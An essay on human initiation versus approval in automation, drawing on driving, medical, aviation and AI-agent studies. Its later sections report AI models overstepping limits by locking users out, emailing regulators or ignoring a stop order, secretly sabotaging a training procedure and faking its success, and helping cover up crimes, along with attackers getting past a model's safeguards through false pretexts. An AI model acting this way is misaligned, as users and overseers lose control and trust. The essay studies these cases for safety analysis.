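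The PARTS estimate leaves out such crashes because it covers only front-to-rear crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead. A rough calculation suggests that automatic braking still prevents far more crashes than it causes. PARTS counted 115,223 front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic braking. If the systems cut these crashes by 49.1 per cent, the same cars would otherwise have had about 226,000, so the systems prevented roughly 111,000. The Nissan, Hyundai and Daimler figures together come to 42 crashes or fires. Even if 99 out of 100 went unreported, the total would be only 4,200. The two sets of figures cover different vehicles and periods, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a lot of error.

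Carmakers accept some misses to keep false braking this rare. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, says an unnecessary warning does little harm because the driver remains in control, whereas sudden braking for no reason can endanger the traffic behind. It expects designers of systems that intervene to choose inaction more often when in doubt, even though action is sometimes needed.

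### Who should press the button on a defibrillator

Public defibrillators are close to the joint design in the worked example. A rescuer opens the device and sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. If it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct, a semi-automatic model tells the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic model gives the shock itself. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* calls the semi-automatic kind "automated" and the other "automatic", terms that are easy to confuse.

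A human starts the rescue with both models, so the fully automatic device is an example of completion, unlike an implanted defibrillator, which nobody has to start. The button on the other model adds an approval step, so comparing the two models tests whether a second human decision prevents errors after a person has started the rescue.

Recordings from real emergencies suggest that requiring an operator to press a defibrillator's shock button causes more errors than it could prevent. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times. The advice was wrong in 44 cases, and only two of the shocks that followed wrong advice changed the patient's heart rhythm. But in 59 cases the patient got no shock after the device advised one.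 The operator failed to deliver it in 33 of them, removed the device or had it removed in 17, and pressed the off button in eight.

A rescuer with no medical training would also struggle to catch a wrong recommendation, because they usually have no independent way to check the device's analysis of the heart rhythm.

Fully automatic devices would have prevented at most 41 of the 129 errors that Zijlstra and colleagues recorded, although they suggest that such devices might prevent most of the errors. The 129 include wrong advice to shock, wrong advice not to shock (26 cases) and undelivered shocks. A device that fires by itself would probably have prevented the 33 errors in which the operator didn't deliver the shock, and perhaps the eight in which the operator switched the device off. It wouldn't have corrected wrong advice, much of which came from how people used the device.

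The usual argument for the button is that a rescuer can hold back the shock until nobody is touching the patient. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) tested this by randomly assigning one of the two models to 176 untrained people, who had to treat a manikin while a bystander touched its arm. Both rescuer and bystander were clear of the manikin during the shock in 34 per cent of cases with the automatic device, but in only 18 per cent with the semi-automatic one. The automatic device gave more spoken instructions, and rescuers who had a button to press may have paid less attention to the bystander. The size of the difference is uncertain because the analysis left out 26 participants for technical problems or departures from the protocol, but the results give no evidence that the button protected anyone.

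Accidental shocks also seem to do limited harm. A review, *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?*, found 29 adverse events in the medical literature. Rescuers and bystanders mostly reported tingling and minor burns, and none suffered an immediately life-threatening condition from a shock meant for a patient. But discharging a defibrillator directly into a healthy person's chest can kill them.

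One advantage of the button is that people expect it. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 first-year medical students on a manikin, half with each model. On average, students gave the first shock after 77.5 seconds with the semi-automatic device and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one. A week later, after a short lecture, the times were 55 and 59.6 seconds. A programmed three-second delay in the automatic model explains only part of the gap.

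In the second test, three students with the automatic model gave no shock. Its voice prompts had confused them, and they switched the device off while looking for a shock button. Everyone with the semi-automatic model succeeded. Removing a human step can therefore introduce a new error if people still try to do it, though clearer prompts might solve this problem.

The delay probably matters less than a shock that is never delivered. Beckers and colleagues cite an estimate that survival falls by 10 per cent for each minute without treatment. At that rate, a 4.6-second delay would lower survival by less than 1 per cent. In the emergency recordings, operators failed to deliver about 3 per cent of the advised shocks.

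### Marks on request in mammograms

In breast screening, computer-aided detection software can mark possible cancers on a mammogram automatically or assess an area only when a radiologist asks. Most systems showed the marks automatically, either alongside the image or after the radiologist had looked at it alone. Hupse and colleagues (2013) compared automatic marks with an interactive version, which showed results only for areas that readers asked about. The interactive version was more effective at detecting masses.

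That result favours having the human start, but it may not carry over to real screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) points out that Hupse and colleagues used images in which cancer was common, and that readers saw some images more than once. In real screening, fewer than 1 per cent of mammograms typically contain a cancer, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

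In Kunar's own experiment, cancers were less common, though still more common than in real screening. Twenty students with no previous training each looked at 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The computer's marks were deliberately unreliable. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the normal images also had marks. In the automatic condition, the marks appeared with the image. In the interactive condition, students first gave an answer, and the computer then asked whether they wanted to check it against the marks.

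The results followed the same pattern as the worked example. Students missed 32 per cent of the cancers when they had to request the marks, compared with 26 per cent when the marks appeared automatically. Their false alarm rate was lower with marks on request, at 17 per cent rather than 30. Overall, they were no better at distinguishing cancers from normal tissue in one condition than in the other.

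The value of this tradeoff depends on how rare cancer is. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the students' error rates would mean six more missed cancers and about 1,300 fewer false alarms with marks on request. Trained radiologists raise far fewer false alarms, so their numbers would be quite different. But when an emergency is rare, even a small change in the false alarm rate affects many more people than a change in the miss rate.

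Students asked for the marks in only 34 per cent of trials, even though the computer offered them every time. They weren't significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer to find, and people who have overlooked a cancer often don't know that they need help. Bailey's students likewise made little use of automation they had to switch on. When students did check the marks, they missed about as many cancers as in the automatic condition.

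Kunar's second experiment avoided this by always showing the marks after the student had given a first answer. This led to fewer misses than showing the marks immediately, without increasing false alarms. Students still made an independent judgement, but they didn't have to ask for the marks to get a second opinion. According to Kunar, US regulators already required radiologists to read each image alone before seeing the marks.

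Automatic marks can influence radiologists' decisions even when the marks are wrong. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a study of 315 women with cancer and 861 without, in which 64 per cent of all cases had at least one mark. Marks were correlated with decisions to call women back for more tests, among healthy women as well as those with cancer. This doesn't show that the marks caused the decisions, since the software may mark the same harmless shadows that radiologists find suspicious. If so, their errors aren't independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence of cancer than it appears.

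All of this applies to software whose marks are only modestly accurate. Better detection strengthens the case for showing marks unprompted. If software finds most cancers and rarely marks normal tissue, showing its marks unprompted causes few false alarms, while hiding them until someone asks still misses the cancers that nobody asked about.

### When a person and an AI decide together

The results for defibrillators and mammograms fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

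The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on the people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened its performance by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent.

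A person and an AI together do better than either would alone only if the person knows when to overrule the AI. People who are good at a task can often recognise a bad suggestion, while people who are worse at it than the AI may reject good advice and accept bad advice. The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, AI will do better alone on more tasks, and on those tasks a human's approval or rejection is more likely to add errors than to remove them.

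This is stronger evidence against having a person approve an AI's actions than against having a person initiate them. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight is giving it a fact it lacked, that someone wants to travel, rather than checking its answer. How accurately people spot fake reviews is a poor guide to how well they supply such facts.

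Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, are more like completing an action a person started, because a person typically asks for the work and the AI does much of it. Combinations of a person and an AI did significantly better on these tasks than on decisions. They gained 0.19 standard deviations over the better of the two alone, but with only 34 results, the gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is how an amplify-only agent would divide the work.

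## Whether people stay attentive and skilled

The worked example in the last section assumed that the person starts the right action in 80 per cent of emergencies, whatever the machine does. But a person who works beside a reliable machine for months may watch less closely and get worse at the job. Supporters of amplify-only designs argue that their rule guards against this, because someone who must start every action has to keep looking for reasons to act, whereas the attention of someone who supervises a machine or approves its proposals can lapse.

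Drifting does the most harm when the machine breaks down. Suppose the person in the example relaxes because the machine can also act, and now responds to only 40 per cent of emergencies. Together they still catch 9.7 of the 10 emergencies, down from 9.9, because the machine catches nearly all of them. But if the machine stops working, the person catches only 4 of the 10 instead of 8.

### Why people stop checking

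*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem in industrial plants, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lack a good standard for checking the computer's decisions. The computer was installed because it decides faster or better than a person, so they can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

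People who control a plant by hand avoid part of this problem. Bainbridge thought that they would notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use for control, but might be just as poor as people who only monitor at noticing changes on the others. An amplify-only design should have roughly the same effect. For example, a driver who has to do the braking watches the road ahead, but has no added reason to watch the engine temperature.

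Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Attending to the manual tasks instead can be reasonable. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 actions and each check takes ten seconds, a person spends nearly three hours checking for every mistake found. However, a single mistake may do far more harm than the loss of three hours.

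A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation of a task correlated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51) and a somewhat lower workload (−0.24). More automation also correlated with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29) and poorer performance when the machine failed and people had to take over (−0.34). These figures are Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

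Six experiments compared machines that only supplied information with machines that also helped to choose or carry out the action, and the pattern was much stronger in these. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure, although only two of the six appear to have measured takeover. This favours amplify-only designs, in which the person chooses the action. It counts against designs in which the person approves the machine's proposals, because the machine has already chosen the action it proposes.

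Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, came close to testing the claim directly. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic in which 30 pairs of aircraft were due to pass too close together. For half the students, the system prevented these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. For the rest, it highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, some of which would pass safely, and the students decided which pairs to separate and did it themselves. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, and the students who had been acting for themselves resolved these faster.

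A system that fails on one conflict in five gives people plenty of reason to stay alert, so the experiment is weak evidence about machines that almost never fail. The students also resolved fewer of the conflicts the system missed when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average, which is some evidence against a design that gives people more to do.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. Their role was closer to approval than to initiation, so having any real part in the action may help people stay attentive. Performance matters as well as attention. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people performed worse when they did everything by hand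 than when software agents acted with their consent or acted unless they objected.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments did use students. The direction of the results seems fairly reliable, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a control room or an office.

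### Pilots who consented without noticing the problem

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that needs a person's approval before it acts. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred this to automation that acts on its own, mainly because it left them in control. They were more willing to let the automation act first when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. About 78 per cent reported that automation had surprised them.

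*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots notice problems with the actions they consent to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction combined incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst with errors in how the automation carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected.

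Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, argues that pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They look for signs that what they expected has happened, so they easily miss an additional, unexpected action by the automation. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the stored altitude limits for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the other direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect the deleted limits.

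The pilot started that action by entering the runway, but this didn't help with the part the computer added. Starting an action seems to keep people's attention on what they meant to do, and it protects them best when they can predict what the machine will add. Prediction is harder when the effect comes much later. Olson points out that people are also less likely to catch an error after a long delay, because they forget what they entered, and on long flights a relief crew may take over in between. Someone who gives an AI agent a one-line request in the morning and reads the result in the afternoon is in much the same position.

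Doing a step by hand can also keep people informed. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

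### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest test of human approval for AI agents comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to require the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026 the company replaced the approval prompts on most of its subscription plans with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supported the decision.

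A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

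Adding the testers' judgement to the check would have stopped only six more commands, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. If the testers' catches had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, instead of six.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, which also lets its agent run for longer without stopping. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than ordinary users, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click through prompts quickly get there sooner. But even 17 per cent is very low, and only an enormous bias could account for the gap between it and the automated check.

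Anthropic's data on ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, cover more of the work, and come while the user can still change the approach. Some rejections must mean only that the user wanted something different, but even those users had to read the plan.

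Reviewing a plan helps only if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

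The experiment measured how often people notice a bad proposal among many good ones, not how often they would start a dangerous action themselves. But it does undermine one popular way of strengthening an amplify-only agent, which is asking the user to confirm each step of a task they started.

Experienced users seem to prefer monitoring an agent to approving each of its steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers have little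 need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to match a preference they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten. And interruptions don't measure vigilance against harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

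Waiting to interrupt is also the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain. This monitoring gets harder as the work gets more complex. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of the actions in simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67 per cent in complex ones. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it.

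### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A design can include an element of human initiation by making people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to give their own answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI.

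Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once. But participants still accepted some bad suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which suggests that a company choosing features by customer satisfaction would tend to drop those designs. The three designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

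Experts behave a little differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, each of whom examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise. (Horvitz, who proposed the threshold for machine initiative, was one of the researchers.)

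The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first took no extra time, but these radiologists found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists in this study, so ignoring it was not a good result. Yet the group that saw its assessment immediately gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also followed it when it was wrong.

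This suggests a drawback of having humans initiate actions that supporters of the design seldom discuss. Someone who has already decided on an action may be committed to it, and so harder to persuade when a machine warns of a mistake. The radiologists had made only a provisional diagnosis. A person who has begun to act may be even harder to persuade, though the study didn't test that.

Showing advice automatically after people give a provisional answer at least doesn't depend on them asking for help, which Kunar's students usually didn't do. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to ask users what they expect a task to change before showing them its proposed changes. That would be tedious for every file, but reasonable before an irreversible action.

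### Losing the skill to take over

People can look back at a screen in a second, but they need longer to understand what is on it. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time.

Skill takes even longer to recover. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. A former expert who has spent years supervising may therefore perform like a beginner when they have to take over because something has gone wrong. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge added that following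 a computer's advice gives no practice in working out what to do, and the same applies to approving an AI agent's proposals. The automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors at Polish clinics performed without AI. They reported that the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these examinations after the clinics introduced AI assistance than before. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the decline. The AI marked suspicious areas on the screen unprompted while the doctor carried out the examination. The doctors therefore started and performed every action themselves, but may still have lost some of their ability to notice what needed action.

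Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so its user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the work itself, and people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill.

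The paper also hypothesises that the problem could reinforce itself, but it does not measure this effect. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first point is stronger than the second. Users of Claude Code have adapted in one sense, by switching off prompts they had stopped reading, but this did not restore their attention. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell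 and colleagues accept that these would help, but point out that using them requires the skills that people are losing.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having users record a view before seeing the agent's, grouping related changes for review, rotating staff and requiring regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did much the same thing once, and a company that did it every month could find out whether its reviewers were still reading the output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might use for other purposes.

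### Measuring dependence

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose numbers for telling help that preserves skill from help that erodes it. They use "amplification" for assistance that improves results without weakening the person, whoever starts the action. Let Q_H be the person's score on a task alone, Q_A the AI's score alone, and Q_HA their score together. The gain from working together is

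CAI* = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A),

the dependency ratio is

D = Q_A / Q_HA,

and the drift in the person's unaided skill between times t₁ and t₂ is

HCDR = (Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose a translator scores 60 alone, an AI scores 80, and together they score 88. CAI* is then 0.10, a gain of 10 per cent over the AI alone, and D is about 0.91. If the translator's unaided score falls to 54 after a year, the drift is −6 points a year. Di Santi and Florida would then classify the arrangement as delegation, despite the good results.

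Whenever the AI is better than the person, the dependency ratio D equals 1/(1 + CAI*), so it only restates the gain. Di Santi and Florida treat values from 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced collaboration, but D falls to 0.8 only if the pair beats the AI by 25 per cent, which would take a perfect score if the AI alone scores 80 out of 100. A user who starts and directs every action would therefore count as dependent simply because the AI is good.

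The drift measure is much more useful, and it requires only a periodic test with the AI switched off. A comparison group who work without AI would show how much skills change anyway. So far the proposal has been tested only in a computer simulation. In the basic version, a person and an AI working together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when the simulated people lost no skill. The pair did so only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result. The simulation shows how the measures behave, but not how fast real people lose skill.

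### Whether amplifiers breed reliance

An amplifier should damage skill less than a machine that completes the work, because the person still performs some version of the whole action. But the person doesn't practice the part the machine supplies. Someone wearing a device that multiplies force by ten pushes with 20 newtons to get 200. If the power fails, the same push delivers only 20, and the wearer's sense of how hard to push is wrong for the job. Bainbridge thought this kind of skill fades first.

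How much this matters probably depends on how often the amplifier operates. Brake assist is unlikely to make drivers dependent, since most of them never trigger it. Power steering operates at every turn, and if it fails on a bend, the driver may be startled by how heavy the wheel becomes.

People may not notice their reliance growing. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment in which a computer helped or hindered people to different degrees during a continuous task. They felt more in control with 33 per cent automation than with none. Under full automation they felt less in control than with none, yet their ratings of performance kept rising. The experiment didn't test them afterwards without help, but it suggests that a person relying on an amplifier could feel unusually capable.

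Doing part of a task doesn't guarantee that people pay attention to it either. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed while the driver steers. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) concludes that drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road, whereas drivers of highly automated cars can turn to something else. But when drivers did other tasks, they were less aware of the situation with either system than in manual driving.

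The larger risk comes from AI completing the tasks that people start. A programmer who starts every task by typing a request gets plenty of practice deciding what to build and describing it, but little practice writing code, and judging the agent's work requires that skill. Requiring a human to start every action doesn't address this risk.

The best-supported remedy is to give people the whole job back periodically. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists returning control to the operator at intervals among the known ways to prevent complacency. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

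## Misuse by the person who starts the action

The design's most obvious weakness is that it does not protect against a person who wants to do harm, even if that person is attentive and skilled. An amplify-only machine strengthens whatever the person starts, so a more capable machine lets them do more harm. The rule does protect people from a machine with bad aims, because such a machine can do nothing until someone tells it to.

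### An espionage campaign that people started

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

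Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made decisions at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. They chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to take. In one stage, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, so the figure measures activity rather than importance. Choosing a target takes little effort, but the attack would not have happened without that choice.

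An amplify-only rule would have allowed all of this, since a person started each intrusion and the agent completed it. Extra approval steps wouldn't have helped, because the attackers were the ones approving. A cap on the number of steps per human start would have slowed the attackers, but also every honest user with a long task.

The attackers also needed people to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. That obstacle comes from the model's unreliability, not from any safety rule, and it will shrink as models improve. The case is not isolated. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyber operations.

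### Declining, warning and acting

A machine could have the power to refuse to help a wrongdoer, to warn them, or to act against them. These powers protect against quite different things, and only some fit an amplify-only design.

An AI that follows this rule can refuse to help, because the rule doesn't oblige it to assist with whatever a human starts. When it refuses, it takes no action of its own, and the person can do only what they could do unaided. Refusal therefore protects others most where the AI would have contributed most. If the AI had refused, the spies would have had to find another tool or do most of the work themselves, but a manager who wants to shred one incriminating file could easily do it without help.

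A model has to recognise wrongdoing before it can decline to help. The spies got past Claude's training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Newer models are not always better at resisting such lies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, and cooperates slightly more with misuse.

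Models may also recognise a crime and help anyway. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models were told to help suppress evidence of crime to protect a company's authority and profits. Most complied, very often reasoning explicitly that they were covering up a crime. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted, but they may have trained on similar examples or recognised the test, because the researchers based the scenario on one of Anthropic's.

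Warning also fits this design, if the machine warns the person who started the action and leaves the decision to them. It helps people who are about to do harm by mistake, such as a founder who doesn't know that a lawyer must first approve a letter to investors. It does very little against someone determined to do harm, and may show them what they need to hide. If the machine warns anyone else, it has taken an action that no human started.

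Because the AI never initiates actions, the design rules out acting against the user, for example by locking them out of a system or writing to the police. Such actions can prevent harm that would happen even without the AI's help. If an AI refuses to help a drug company hide deaths in a clinical trial, the company can still hide them by other means, but an email to the regulator might stop the company.

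*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which the same model refused some actions and took others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it refused to send the notice to investors. In a third, it sent the notice, later found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer. Marcus told it to stop, but it then warned investors not to rely on the notice.

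Only the second run stayed within an amplify-only design without helping the fraud, but Marcus could still have sent the notice himself. The third run protected the investors better, though the model was partly undoing harm it had helped cause.

In the espionage case, the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over ten days its staff investigated, banned accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities. A refusal by the model couldn't have provided this protection. A monitor that alerts staff does initiate something, but only a human investigation, and the agent doing the user's work needs no power to act on its own. This seems better than giving the agent that power, though users must accept monitoring by the company. It also fails when attackers run a model on their own computers, where no company monitors its use.

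### Models that reported wrongdoing unprompted

The best-known evidence about AI acting against its users comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in 2025. Testers placed the model in scenarios where its users were committing egregious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It then frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. It took similar, somewhat less extreme actions when the instructions were subtler.

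In one scenario, the model managed information for a fictional drug company and found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. A simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed two US government offices and copied in a financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation.

Anthropic searched 414 audit transcripts for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Opus 4 (14 per cent), compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. The audits deliberately put models in unusual situations, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary use. The count also includes actions other than reporting wrongdoing.

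In October 2025, Anthropic tested what leads models to report wrongdoing. It gave seven models routine work in fictional organisations, such as summarising documents, and hid signs of wrongdoing in the files, varying one condition at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less autonomy, when the organisation's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for whistleblowing in the original scenario, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.25. When the instructions did not grant autonomy, GPT-5 scored below 0.05.

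The models responded to how severe the wrongdoing was and whether leaders were involved, which suggests some judgement, since reporting outside an organisation makes most sense when its leaders are part of the problem. But models sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to reduce harm.

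Lynch and colleagues found that models acted on disagreements even when nobody had committed a crime. In their simulation, an AI company was about to run a training procedure that the model had opposed on welfare grounds because it might remove an AI's ability to withdraw consent. The project's leader had heard the objections and decided to proceed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the procedure in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training appear to succeed while having no effect, and admitted this only when asked directly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

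The team was looking for scenarios that produce failures, and 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often wrote that it might be in a test. Even so, the results show that a model with the power to stop wrongdoing may use that power to overrule a decision it disagrees with.

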